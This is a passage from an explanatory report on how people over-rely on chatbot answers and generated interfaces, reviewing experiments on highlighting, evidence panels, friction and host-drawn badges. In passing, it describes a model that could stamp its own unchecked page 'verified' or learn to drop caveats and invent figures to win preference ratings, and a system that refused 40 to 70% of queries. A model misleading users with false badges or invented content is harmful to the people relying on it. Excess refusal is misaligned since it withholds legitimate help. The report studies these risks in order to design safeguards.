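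| Version | Correct judgements | Opened Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Unmarked text | 78% | 58% |
| False claims highlighted in orange | 66% | 37% |
| True claims highlighted in blue | 78% | 60% |
| False claims removed, with dots in their place | 86% | 59% |
| False claims made vague | 90% | 56% |

People scored lower with orange highlighting than with unmarked text, but with only about 30 people in each group, that difference could be due to chance. People did significantly better with the last two versions than with orange highlighting. Those who saw the vague version also accepted significantly fewer false statements than those who saw the orange one. The versions did not differ significantly in how often people rejected true statements.

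The result for orange is odd, because the highlighting came from the same human labels that decided which judgements counted as correct. Someone who followed it closely could have got nearly everything right. Perhaps people struggled to match a statement to the right phrase when so much of the text was orange. They may also have used the colours instead of checking, since fewer opened Wikipedia, but that difference could be due to chance too.

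The researchers made claims vague by replacing false details with broader statements that were true. For example, "moving to Paris in 1950" could become "moving to another country in the 1950s". In the same way, a generated mortgage page could show property tax as a range when the model's confidence in an exact figure is low.

Unlike the other marks, hiding errors removes wrong claims from the text. This gives people fewer to accept, but doesn't make them better at recognising those that remain. With perfect labels, readers lose only some detail. An automatic detector would miss some false claims and hide some true ones, and readers couldn't tell which. Participants also trusted the system more when it hid its errors (3.9 out of 5, compared with 3.2 for unmarked text), so they might be less careful with any errors it missed.

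Li and Aral also tested highlighting, which lowered trust by 0.16 points on their seven-point scale. Some answers had well-supported statements highlighted in green and disputed ones in orange, while others had only the orange. Trust was 0.34 points lower with orange alone, so if the two versions were about equally common, nearly all of the loss came from the version without green. People also spent about five seconds less on each highlighted answer. That fits the idea that colour can replace careful reading, but the experiment can't show whether people became better at spotting errors.

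### Panels that show the evidence

Provenance displays show how much support a text's claims have, or match each claim with its evidence. Zhang and colleagues, whose 81 participants couldn't tell fluent fabrications from true texts, also tested a panel beside the text. It gave the number of verified claims, such as five out of five, and listed the sources. Another version of the text had only a "Made with AI" label. Participants rated how factual each text was from 0 to 10:

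| | Fabricated texts | True texts |
|---|---|---|
| No mark | 6.28 | 5.78 |
| "Made with AI" label | 5.04 | 6.70 |
| Evidence panel | 3.93 | 8.08 |

The panels produced a wider gap between true and fabricated texts than any other mark described here. But the researchers had set every panel by hand, with full support for the true texts and none for the fabricated ones, so the experiment shows that people will use a panel that is always right. Some of the gap may also come from the texts' subjects, because the only fabricated text with a panel was about matcha tea and the only true text with no mark was about quantum computing.

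A real product would have to work out the panel's contents automatically. Zhang and colleagues proposed a score, which in simplified form is:

Score = (1 − P) × tanh(E ÷ 5)

To find P, a program has the model answer the same question five times and calculates the share of pairs of answers that contradict each other. E is the amount of evidence a web search finds for the claims. Each search result counts for more if it comes from a reputable website and contains the claim's keywords. The program cubes the share of keywords that match, so a page with half of them gets an eighth of the full weight. The tanh function levels off as evidence accumulates, which keeps the score below 1.

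The researchers tested the score on 200 answers, 41 of which another model judged to be false. Given one true and one false answer, the score ranked the true one higher only 53.5% of the time, barely better than chance. The figure for the evidence part alone was 47%, since many web pages can repeat the same popular misconception. The contradiction part was the most accurate, at 60%, but it can't detect a mistake that the model makes every time. Scoring an answer took between 17 and 26 seconds on average.

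A panel based on this score would often show strong support for false answers. If people trusted it as much as they trusted the perfect one, they could believe a fabrication more than they would with no panel. The researchers did not test that case.

*PaperTrail* automatically links a chatbot's claims to evidence in research papers. It also shows claims in the papers that the answer left out, which a citation does not do. For comparison, participants used an interface with ordinary links to passages in the papers.

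The 26 participants, all in research roles at NASA, edited two drafts of about 300 words on papers about missions to Mars. A language model had written the drafts. As mentioned earlier, the display lowered trust in the model (from 4.22 out of 7 with ordinary links to 3.68) but did not significantly change reliance. The researchers measured reliance by how much of the draft people left alone:

Reliance = 1 − (number of word changes ÷ length of the longer version)

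The score for how much of the draft people kept was 0.75 with the new display and 0.73 with the links. But this score doesn't show whether people accepted fewer wrong claims. Someone who corrects the only false number in a 300-word draft scores nearly 1, almost the same as someone who misses it and changes nothing. An editor who rewrites accurate sentences for style scores lower than either.

But participants rated the display as less usable than the ordinary links (4.5 out of 7, compared with 5.1). It also missed some claims. The program found 88% of the claims that people had marked in a set of scientific texts. It found 62% on another set, although a language model had produced the list of claims it was checked against.

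### Arguments for and against

An explanation gives people reasons to accept an answer, and a language model can write one for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one. In the experiment with Theta, explanations without sources raised acceptance of right answers by 11 points and of wrong answers by about 5. They also reduced the share of people who wanted to ask a follow-up question, from 71% to 28% for right answers and from 65% to 28% for wrong ones.

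Explanations did help when they exposed the error. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% of the time when it was consistent. This comparison rests on only three questions, which may have differed from the others in other ways, but it suggests that readers can find a mistake when the explanation includes the facts they need.

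A designer can also ask the model for reasons to doubt its answer. One group in the false-trust experiment by Palod and colleagues saw arguments for and against each answer. Their approximate results, beside those of the two groups compared earlier, were:

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% |
| Explanation supporting the answer | 75% | 58% |
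| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

When people saw arguments on both sides, they accepted fewer wrong answers and more right ones than when they saw the answer alone, which is what a good mark should achieve. Compared with the one-sided explanation, arguments on both sides lowered overreliance by 11 points but also lowered acceptance of right answers by 7 points. Judgements were slightly more accurate overall, at about 60% instead of 58%.

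With 25 people in each group, the standard error of a difference is about 7 points. The 11-point gap in overreliance is about 1.5 standard errors, and the 6-point gap between the both-sides and answer-only groups is less than one standard error.

The method could plausibly work because an argument against a wrong answer can identify the actual mistake, while an argument against a right one has to rely on something false or unimportant. A reader who can tell the difference can use the argument to judge the answer. For the savings calculator, an argument against the $502,000 figure might point out that it ignores inflation. But a reader who can't judge the arguments may just become less confident in every answer.

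### From paragraphs to pages

All of these experiments tested the marks on text answers, some with a panel beside the text, and none tested them on a chart, a calculator or any other generated interface. The results may not hold for these interfaces, because a number on an interactive page often has no single source. A link can support the property tax rate in a mortgage calculator without supporting the formula that uses it. Once the user moves a slider, the page shows a result that no source contains, and any confidence mark the model gave the original figure may no longer apply.

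A page could deal with this by showing the formula and marking each input separately. The user could then see that the tax rate comes from a county website and that the insurance cost is a guess, but she would still have to notice for herself if something was missing from the formula. Colour also needs more care on a page than in a paragraph, because people may read red and green on a financial chart as losses and gains.

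The table compares the marks by their effects in text, where "unknown" means that researchers measured only trust or editing:

| Mark | Effect on wrong answers | Effect on right answers | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant sources that people can open | Accepted less often (78% to 68%, or 83% to 77% with an explanation) | No fall, and possibly a small rise | Good: 308 people, with the same answers in each version |
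| Irrelevant or broken links | Unknown | Unknown | Good evidence that people often fail to notice them, none on acceptance |
| Red on doubtful numbers | Fewer wrong choices (74% to between 42% and 47%) | No clear change | Moderate: 120 people, but one hard question and an easy way to check |
| Orange on false claims in a long text | No clear improvement | No clear change | Weak: about 30 people per group |
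| False claims removed or made vague | Fewer to accept, and a clear improvement over orange highlighting when vague | No clear change | Moderate, but only with accurate human labels |
| Evidence panel that is always right | Rated much less factual | Rated more factual | Moderate for a perfect panel, none for a real one |
| Evidence matched to each claim | Unknown, though trust in the model fell | Unknown | Weak: 26 people |
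| One-sided explanation | Accepted more often | Accepted more often | Good: the larger experiment is clear, and the smaller one agrees |
| Arguments for and against | Accepted less often (53% to 47%) | Accepted more often (61% to 68%) | Weak: 25 people per group |

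## Friction, fixed components and safeguards outside the model's control

Source links and coloured numbers help only people who look at them. A designer can also require users to do something before accepting an answer, or limit what the model can put on the page. Researchers have tested extra steps in several experiments, though not on generated interfaces. The argument for limiting the page is based mostly on how the software works.

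### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing is a design that makes people think before they see or accept a machine's answer. It began in fields such as medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt hasty decisions. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested it with AI advice. They showed people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested swaps, and it picked the right ingredient to remove 75% of the time.

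Some designs showed the AI's suggestion and an explanation at once. The cognitive forcing designs made people click to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or choose for themselves before they saw it. For the choice of which ingredient to remove, the results from 199 people were:

| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong (overreliance) | – | 64% | 48% |
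| Chose correctly when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose correctly over all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance by 16 percentage points, but people still followed almost half of the wrong advice. When they also had to choose the replacement, overreliance was 26% with forcing and 30% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

People chose correctly much more often when the AI was wrong, but their overall score hardly changed. The figures imply that when the AI was right, the share of correct choices fell from about 72% to about 67%. People became somewhat better at telling good advice from bad (d′, the signal detection measure of this ability, rose from roughly 0.2 to 0.5), but they also became less willing to accept advice overall.

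Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64). Trust in the AI and the desire to use it frequently fell significantly only among people who enjoy hard thinking. Those people also had the clearest drop in overreliance, from 77% to 57%. When the AI was wrong, people tended to do best with the designs they liked and trusted least. A company that chooses designs by user ratings might therefore drop the ones that prevent the most mistakes.

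### Thinking or just waiting?

The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the meal experiment can't show whether people benefited from thinking or from waiting. Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these effects in *Who Thinks First?*. They asked 398 people to write a short essay on the four-day working week. One group could use an ordinary chatbot from the start. A second began with a tutor-like assistant and could switch to the ordinary chatbot only after writing down a position and a supporting argument. A third could use the ordinary chatbot after the same delays as people in the second group, however much they had written, and a fourth had no AI.

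| | Ordinary chatbot | Access after writing | Access after a matched delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages to the assistant | 3.4 | 7.7 | 5.4 |
| Share of the essay copied word for word from the assistant | 47% | 27% | 25% |

People who had to write first used the assistant more and copied less from it than people with the ordinary chatbot. But people who only had to wait for access copied just as little. Of the 60 people in this group who got access before they finished, 16 still had an empty page when it arrived, so waiting had not made them start. Another 34 never got access, some because of a faulty timer, which may have reduced the group's copying.

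Everyone then looked for errors in eight AI-written passages, without an assistant. People who had written first finished this task faster than the other two AI groups and spotted flawed passages about as accurately. Total time on the two tasks did not differ significantly. Across all four groups, people identified only 779 of 1,592 flawed passages. The experiment suggests that early effort can save time later, but not that it helps people catch more errors.

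*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) also reports mixed results. In its experiment, 400 people answered logic or estimation questions, saw a language model's advice and answered again. The advice came with a disclaimer, had its uncertain parts highlighted, or left the answer implicit. These changes reduced overreliance but generally did not improve appropriate reliance, which also requires accepting good advice. People sometimes became more confident after wrongly accepting or rejecting the advice.

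What people have to think about may matter too. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people an AI's plan and draft for each of five writing tasks, and planted errors in three of the plans. Before giving a final verdict, one group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan, another had to say what would happen if an important step changed or failed, a third did both, and a control group did neither.

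Overreliance was lowest with the assumptions question and highest with the what-if question, although people found the what-if question more helpful. Only the difference between those two was statistically clear, so the experiment doesn't firmly establish that either question is better than none. A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, ranks the groups for accuracy in the opposite order. It also reverses the difference between tasks with and without errors, so the paper may have mislabelled the outcome.

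For the savings calculator, the question about assumptions seems more promising of the two, because it might lead a user to notice that the page assumes constant prices. In the experiment, however, a language model wrote the list of suggested assumptions that people could choose from. A model that overlooks inflation when it builds the calculator may overlook it again when it writes the list.

Friction can also waste effort. Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, tried six designs with 24 people. One blurred the answer unless the user held down four keys at once, and another asked users to draft their own answer before the chatbot replied. All six increased workload and the time people took, but also made people feel that the resulting text was more their own. Extra effort on the task helped, while extra effort on operating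 the interface got in the way. Chen and Gero did not measure whether people accepted fewer wrong answers.

### When the reasoning appears

Many chatbots can display the reasoning behind an answer, and a designer might delay it in the hope of making people think. Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Reasoning*, showed 68 people answers to factual questions with a step-by-step rationale. Depending on the group, the rationale appeared with the answer, after a brief delay, or when the user clicked a button. People accepted 89% of the answers with an immediate rationale, 95% with a delayed one and 88% with one on demand. The differences could be due to chance, and with about 23 people per group the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

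Delaying the rationale is also a weaker intervention than delaying the advice. In the meal experiment, people could form their own view before they saw the AI's suggestion. Delaying only the rationale doesn't allow this, because people have already read the answer.

Two other features did affect how often people accepted answers. People accepted 94% of answers with a correct rationale and 86% with a flawed one. They accepted 96% when the rationale ended with a statement of certainty and 84% when it ended with a statement of doubt. But these comparisons did not test whether people accept wrong answers. In the paper's example, the answer that Miami isn't on the West Coast is correct, but the flawed rationale places Miami in California, so someone who rejected the answer because of the rationale would be rejecting a correct answer.

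### Friction where the answer is doubtful

Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, argue that an interface should add friction in proportion to the risk of relying on an answer. It should judge that risk from signals such as the quality of the retrieved documents, the agreement between sources, or whether the model's answers keep the same meaning when it answers the same question repeatedly. It should not use the model's stated confidence, which tends to be high whether or not the answer is right.

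A hypothetical example shows what selective friction could save. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong, and a reliability signal can pick out 100 answers that include 30 of the wrong ones. Suppose also that a 30-second wait lowers acceptance of wrong answers by 16 points, as forcing did for the first choice in the meal experiment.

| | Waits | Errors present | Errors no longer accepted | Waiting time per error avoided |
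|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friction on every answer | 1,000 | 50 | 8 | About 63 minutes |
| Friction on doubtful answers | 100 | 30 | About 5 | About 10 minutes |

Selective friction adds far less delay per error avoided, but it leaves 20 errors without any friction. Users might take the lack of a delay as a sign that those answers are safe.

The signal also has to be reliable. Zhang and colleagues' evidence score was barely better than chance. Karnatak and colleagues warn that friction can backfire when it directs attention to a misleading cue. A user who has to study an inflated confidence score may end up more convinced that the answer is right.

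They also describe a case where warnings became more useful as they became rarer. An AI system for development research at first refused to answer 40% to 70% of the time, because it had only about 50 reports to search. Users concluded that the system wasn't very capable. After its library grew to more than 4,000 reports, it refused less than 10% of the time, and users could take a refusal as a sign that the evidence was thin. This is an observation from one product, not a controlled test. Nobody has tested the proposal for selective friction as a whole.

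### Ten answers in place of one

A language model chooses each word partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025), in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, showed 19 people this variation. Each person considered one question with a single answer from GPT-4, with ten answers, and with ten answers in which colours marked similar passages. Trust and workload did not differ significantly between the three displays, but a sample this small could easily miss an effect.

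In interviews, several participants said they had compared the answers. One saw the disagreement on a logic puzzle and concluded that the model "has no idea what it's talking about". Another said that if the main answer was always the same, "I wouldn't even check Google". Relying on agreement is risky because a model can repeat a mistake. The puzzle asked which of three women has an elder brother. Eight of the ten answers the paper reprints begin by naming Keira, who is the oldest child in her family. The other two begin with Clarissa, the right answer, so a user who went with the majority would have been wrong.

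A generated interface usually presents one result of this partly random process as a finished tool. Suppose a model leaves inflation out of 70% of the savings calculators it builds. A user who sees one calculator has a 30% chance of getting one that includes inflation. If she could see n of them, the chance that at least one included it would be:

P = 1 − 0.7ⁿ

With three calculators the chance is about 66%, and with ten it is about 97%. If the model always leaves inflation out, adding more calculators will not reveal the mistake.

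Few people would want to compare ten pages with different layouts. The host application could instead have the model build several calculators, run them all on the same inputs and show the user only the range of results. If the range ran from $207,000 to $502,000, she would see that something important was unsettled. This proposal is an inference from how the models work, and carrying it out would multiply the cost of each page.

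### What a component catalogue can check

The host application can also limit what the model draws. Xiao (2026), in *shinygenui*, explains how this works in a software package for building data tools:

1. The developer writes a catalogue of components, such as a histogram with a slider, and specifies what information each one accepts.
2. The user asks a question in a chat.
3. The model chooses components and fills in the details, such as which column of the data to plot.
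4. The software checks those details. If the model has invented a column, the software rejects the request and returns an error message so that the model can try again.
5. The developer's code draws the component and responds when the user moves the slider.

Google's A2UI and Vercel's json-render are larger projects that explore the same general idea. In a histogram built this way, the model names a column and the software reads the numbers from the data, so the model can't invent the chart's values. Because the model supplies data instead of code, it also can't run its own code in the user's browser.

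The check establishes that a value is allowed, not that it is true. The likely results for some common faults are:

| Fault | Does the check stop it? |
|---|---|
| Broken or unsafe page code | Yes, because the model writes none |
| A column that doesn't exist | Yes |
| A real column that doesn't answer the question | No |
| An interest rate of 60% where the limit is 20% | Yes, if the developer set the limit |
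| An interest rate of 7% where the true rate is 6% | No |
| A missing inflation rate | Only if the component requires one |

The last row suggests that a catalogue could prevent some omissions as well as crashes. A developer who knows that people forget inflation can build a savings calculator that won't run without an inflation rate. The model may still enter a bad estimate, but the user will see a field for the rate. This works only for omissions the developer thought of, and it gives up some of the flexibility that makes generated interfaces attractive.

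Like Google's repair programs, a catalogue removes the obvious faults and leaves mostly plausible ones.

### Who draws the badge?

Links, warnings and confidence colours are useful only if they are based on something other than the model's text. A model that writes the whole page can add a green tick, the word "verified" or a row of source labels even if nobody has checked the content. A paragraph can make the same false claim, but a badge may look as if it came from the company that runs the chatbot.

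Such labels can be made without any evidence. In *Effects of a Safety User Interface Bundle on Verification Intentions*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed 200 Chinese adults aged 60 or over screenshots of a chatbot's answers about travel and sleep. Half saw only the answers. The others also saw labels such as "authoritative source A" and advice to check the answer elsewhere. The researchers deliberately used generic labels that did not refer to any actual source.

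The labels and advice raised people's stated intention to check from 4.41 to 4.72 out of 7. People rated the answers as slightly less trustworthy (5.20, compared with 5.39), but their intention to rely on the answers did not change significantly. More people opened an optional panel of source information (42%, compared with 27%), but that difference could be due to chance.

The empty labels did not make people more trusting here, perhaps because they came with a warning. Yu and colleagues did not test the labels without the warning, and none of the answers was wrong, so the study can't show whether the labels or the warning reduce overreliance.

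The way to stop a model from awarding itself a badge is for the host application to draw the badge, in a part of the screen that the model can't alter. Web browsers already do something similar. A website can display a picture of a padlock, but it can't change the real address in the browser's address bar. For a generated interface, the host application would need to show at least four things itself:

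| What the host application shows | How it would know | What it could expose | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source links | Its own record of the pages that the search tool returned | A source the model invented | A real source that doesn't support the claim |
| Origin of each value | A label for values from the user, a named source or the model | A guess that looks like data | An error in the source itself |
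| Formula and assumptions | It does the calculation from the formula it displays | A wrong formula, if the user can read it | An assumption that nobody listed |
| Plain-text version | It copies the values from the page | A mistake that the layout hides, such as months in alphabetical order | Anything the page leaves out |

This list is an inference from how generated pages work and from experiments on text. None of the experiments described here compared marks drawn by the host application with marks drawn by the model.

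If the model writes both the calculator and a description of its formula, the description may differ from the formula the calculator uses, and the user will check the wrong formula. The host application can prevent this by having the model submit the formula as data and using that for both the display and the calculation. If the model also writes a separate text answer, it may not match the page, so the text version should take its values from the page.

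Users would still need to check source links. Karnatak and colleagues cite a test in which three legal research tools gave false or badly supported answers to between 17% and 33% of questions. Some of the tools' citations were to real sources that did not support the claim. A link drawn by the host application would show that the source exists and that the search found it, but a lawyer would have to read the case to know whether it supports the claim.

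A component catalogue makes it easier to protect the marks that the host application draws, because the developer can leave badges out of the catalogue. But most catalogues will need a component for ordinary text, and the model could use it to write "Verified by experts". A model that generates pages freely could also imitate the host application's panel inside the page. Users would then have to remember which part of the screen to trust, and the experiments on checking give little reason to expect that they would.

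### Showing what changed

A page can also mislead by leaving out something that an earlier version contained. *Generative UI as an Accessibility Bridge* (Ryskeldiev, 2026) reports this problem in a browser extension that used a language model to rebuild shopping pages for people who use screen readers, which turn a page into speech or braille. For the fifteen people who tried it, plain text was a considerable improvement as well as a possible safeguard. They rated a text-only rebuilt page 5.0 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.14 for the original, and their median time on a task fell from about 130 seconds to about 25.

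Ryskeldiev's team required each page the model rebuilt to be at least 90% similar in meaning to the original, and put missing product links back. The model once dropped a link to an extended warranty from an Amazon page. A similarity score alone is poor protection against this kind of error, because a long page can lose one important link and still score well above 90%. Ryskeldiev also recommends specifying which elements the model must preserve, such as the price and the shipping option.

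Some participants asked how to return to the original page and how to know what had changed. Ryskeldiev suggested a summary of changes and a way to switch back to the original, but did not test either. A calculator generated by a chatbot usually has no original page to return to, so the host application would have to save each version and compare them. If a user asked for larger type and the model rebuilt the whole calculator, the comparison could show her that the interest rate had also changed from 6% to 5%.

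## What direct tests have measured, and the experiment still needed

To find out whether any of these designs reduces overreliance, researchers have to count the wrong answers people accept. But developers of generated interfaces have mostly measured how much people like them.

### What raters preferred

Leviathan and colleagues tested Google's system on two sets of about 100 prompts. One was a random sample from LMArena, and the other was their own selection of requests for information, such as "Which phone is the best?" They compared generated interfaces with a model's text answers, both formatted and unformatted, the top Google result, and websites by freelance designers, who usually spent three to five hours on each. Two raters saw each pair and chose one result or neither.

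| Generated interface compared with | LMArena prompts (interface preferred, other preferred) | Information prompts (interface preferred, other preferred) |
|---|---|---|
| Unformatted text | 97.0%, 3.0% | 95.5%, 3.5% |
| Formatted text | 82.8%, 13.9% | 90.5%, 6.5% |
| Top search result | 90.0%, 6.7% | 73.5%, 19.0% |
| Designer's website | 35.3%, 50.0% | 30.0%, 55.5% |

The raters did not score factual accuracy, and nobody recorded which claims they believed. They also preferred formatted to unformatted text by 81.1% to 1.1% on the LMArena prompts. Headings and lists don't make an answer more accurate, so presentation alone can probably produce a large preference.

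In *Generative Interfaces for Language Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used Claude 3.7, an older Anthropic model, to build interfaces for 100 queries. They recruited 428 people in the United States to compare these interfaces with text answers on seven qualities and on overall preference. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided the result.

| Quality | Against text from Claude 3.7 (interface, text) | Against text from GPT-4o (interface, text) |
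|---|---|---|
| Overall | 84%, 12% | 69%, 30% |
| Visual appeal | 89%, 3% | 80%, 13% |
| Clarity of information | 85%, 9% | 54%, 38% |
| Efficiency for the task | 81%, 14% | 54%, 41% |

The seven qualities did not include accuracy. The interfaces had their largest lead in visual appeal, and their lead over GPT-4o in clarity and efficiency was much smaller. The comparison with Claude may have favored the interfaces. About a quarter of Claude's answers included an artifact, and the researchers removed it, so raters may sometimes have compared a full page with an incomplete answer.

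The preference was weaker in a further test, in which 76 people judged answers to their own questions. Each person supplied five queries, and they preferred the interface for 50.8% of the queries and the text for 41.1%. The preference may have been weaker because people cared more about the content of these answers, but their queries also differed from the first set.

A few of the raters' comments concerned credibility or professionalism, and 86.5% of those favoured the interface. One rater thought an interface gave "more sound advice", although many said that both versions answered the question reasonably well. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to presentation, but they can't confirm this because the interface and the text did not have identical content.

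They also warn that generated interfaces may persuade people unintentionally or frame a choice in a biased way, especially when the stakes are high. A polished, tool-like page could make people overconfident in false information. They raise this possibility but did not test it.

### What the evaluations leave out

Other evaluations test whether the software works. *I-WebGenBench* (2026) tests models on 201 tasks that involve building interactive scientific web applications. A program checks whether each application compiles, then operates the controls to see whether the page changes. The savings calculator that ignores inflation would pass both checks, because its balance changes whenever someone moves a slider.

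Some researchers replace human raters with simulated ones. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Judge*, had a language model play panels of five people with different personalities and experience. Each simulated person rated a screenshot from 1 to 5 on understanding, trust and reliance, usability, control and transparency, then read the others' reasons and could revise the ratings. Across 7,000 screenshots, the panels' scores correlated at 0.92 with human ratings, compared with 0.72 for a single simulated judge.

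All 14 models the panels assessed scored lowest on transparency (2.4 to 2.9) and highest on understanding (4.5 to 4.9). If people agree with these scores, generated interfaces tend to make their purpose clear but not how they work, which users need to know to check a result.

Even a better imitation of human ratings can't measure overreliance, because nobody can move a slider or open a source in a screenshot. Wu and colleagues also combine trust and reliance in one rating, and their instructions ask for things like landing pages and dashboards rather than answers that could be right or wrong.

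In *When Interfaces Speak*, the simulated user that operated the page received the page's source code and the correct goal, which a person would not have. It might therefore cope with a page that would mislead a real customer.

### How preference could select for polish

Developers can use ratings to choose between versions of a system as well as to report how good it is. Leviathan and colleagues used ratings to compare sets of instructions. In *WebViSE* (2026), a paper on a system for generating websites, four evaluators chose which of two sites they preferred, considering the request, "visual design quality, and interactive experience". If developers keep whichever version wins such comparisons, they may unintentionally select for polish.

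Suppose a rater compares a polished page that contains an error with a plain page that is correct. If she notices the error, she chooses the plain page. If she doesn't, she chooses the polished page with probability q. With n as the chance that she notices the error:

Chance that the polished, wrong page wins = (1 − n) × q

If raters notice 20% of errors (n) and choose the wrong page 80% of the time when they miss the error (q), the wrong page wins 64% of comparisons. With q at 80%, raters must notice more than 37.5% of errors before the wrong page loses most comparisons. The beginners in the ChatGPT chart study tried to verify the data only three times in 60 sessions, so raters who aren't asked to check facts may well notice fewer than 37.5% of errors.

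Selecting pages for polish leaves the error rate unchanged if polished pages contain errors as often as plain ones. The rate would rise if the model learned to make pages more attractive by removing caveats or filling gaps with invented figures.

Chen and colleagues' system automates part of this selection. A language model writes a scoring guide for each query, scores several candidate pages, and uses the best one as the basis for the next round. The process stops when a page scores at least 90 out of 100 or after five rounds. The guides cover content as well as appearance, and raters preferred pages that had gone through this process. But a model may also miss its own mistakes when it scores a page. A developer could reduce the risk by having people check the facts first and then using preference to choose only among the correct pages.

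### The closest experiments

No published randomised experiment appears to have compared how many wrong answers people accept when the same mix of right and wrong answers is shown as text and as the kind of interface that chatbots now generate. Zhou and colleagues came close with their mathematics solutions, but their students knew they were looking for errors. The interactive pages also laid out the reasoning, which a generated calculator usually hides.

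For ordinary information, the closest test is *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT* (Anderl, Klein and colleagues, 2024). Its two experiments, with 1,222 people in total, presented the same information as a chatbot's reply that appeared as if being typed, a voice assistant's speech or a static encyclopedia page. The information on half of the topics contained factual errors or contradictions, and participants rated the credibility of the information on each topic from 1 to 7.

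In both experiments, people distinguished accurate from flawed information better with the static page than with the voice assistant. They also did better with the page than with the chatbot, but that difference was significant only in the second experiment (p = 0.21 in the first, p = 0.029 in the second). Removing the names ChatGPT, Alexa and Wikipedia made no significant difference.

This is mildly encouraging for generated interfaces, because it suggests people may notice more errors when information looks less like a conversation. But the page had no charts or controls, and participants only read, watched or listened. They rated credibility but did not decide whether to act on the information.

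Two other studies varied smaller parts of the display. *Do You Trust ChatGPT?* (Huschens, Briesch and colleagues, 2023) found that people rated text as similarly credible whichever interface it appeared in. *Trust in Generative AI for Health Information Consumption* (Ahmed, Leroy and colleagues, 2026) reported two experiments, the first with 338 students and the second with 563 online workers. Participants saw a patient's discharge instructions beside an AI version that was either correct or wrong in three places. Putting key passages in bold did not significantly change trust in either experiment. Bold type is a small part of what a generated interface adds, so a whole page could have a larger effect.

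### An experiment to compare formats

A direct test would give people identical content in three formats: plain text, a plain interface and a polished interface. Half of the people in each format could inspect the evidence and half could not, which makes six groups. Researchers could prepare the answers as follows:

1. They write about 50 questions that people might ask a chatbot and that have a verifiable answer, such as the monthly cost of a loan or the cheaper of two phone plans.
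2. They write a right and a wrong answer to each. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) offers a method for this. Its researchers had a model write a false answer based on a verified true one, then used human checks and two models to confirm that the answers differed in substance.
3. A language model turns each answer into both kinds of interface. The researchers correct any accidental differences and save the result, so that everyone in a group sees the same page.
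4. They make a second copy of each version, with a button that opens the formula and the relevant passage from a source.

The plain and polished interfaces should have the same charts, controls, recommendations and wording, and differ only in visual finish. The plain one should still look competently made, not childish or broken. A separate group can rate both interfaces beforehand to confirm that they differ in polish but not in legibility.

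The text should have the same tone as the interfaces. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, found that people agreed more with a chatbot's wrong answers when its style was warm. All versions should also appear immediately, because Google's interfaces could take a minute or two to generate, and people might see a long wait as a sign of careful work.

The evidence should come from outside the model where possible. *To Believe or Not To Believe* compared three aids for vetting a model's answers. People judged the answers about as well with retrieved passages as with the full document, and they were faster. They were also fast with a language model's explanation, but they relied on it too much and became less accurate.

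Each participant would receive 16 questions with the model's answers, eight right and eight wrong, and would not know which were which. They would use each answer to make a decision and earn a small bonus for each correct decision. The researchers would tell participants that the model can make mistakes but would not ask them to look for any, since that would make people check more than they normally do.

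The researchers would mainly measure the shares of wrong and right answers that people accept. They would also record how long people take and what checks they make, including sources opened, values entered and outside websites visited. Yazan and colleagues recorded website visits with a browser extension, which is more reliable than asking people afterwards. A trust questionnaire would be a poor substitute for recording checks, because *Verification Without Distrust* found a correlation of only 0.01 between people's trust in chatbots and how often they said they check them.

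Making half the answers wrong gives the researchers plenty of data but is unrealistic. People who notice many errors may become warier, as Anthis and colleagues' bidding experiment suggests. If one format makes errors easier to notice, its users may also become warier of later answers, so the researchers should compare the formats separately on the first few answers.

### What each result would mean

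| Result | What it would support |
|---|---|
| People accept more wrong answers from the plain interface than from text | Charts, controls or layout increase overreliance even without polish |
| People accept more wrong answers from the polished interface than from the plain one | Polish itself increases overreliance |
| Neither interface raises acceptance of wrong answers by more than a small margin set in advance | Generated interfaces need not increase overreliance |
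| Inspectable evidence lowers acceptance of wrong answers, and the formats hardly differ | Particular features matter more than the format |

Interpreting the first two results requires knowing what share of right answers people accepted. Suppose people accept 85% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones when they read them as text, as in the earlier example of 200 answers, and 50% of wrong ones when an interface presents them. If they still accept 85% of the right answers with the interface, d′ falls from 1.29 to 1.04, so they have become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. If they accept 90% of the right answers, d′ barely changes, and the interface has mainly made them more willing to accept any answer. Overreliance rises in both cases, but in the second people also accept more of the right answers.

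The records of what people checked could help explain a difference in reliance. If people using the polished interface opened fewer sources, they may have thought checking was unnecessary. If they checked as often but still missed more errors, the interface may have made the errors harder to find.

### How many people it would take

To compare two groups, researchers need enough judgements of wrong answers to distinguish a real difference from chance. With a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists, the number of independent judgements in each group is:

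n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of wrong answers accepted in the two groups. For a rise from 40% to 50%, n is about 385.

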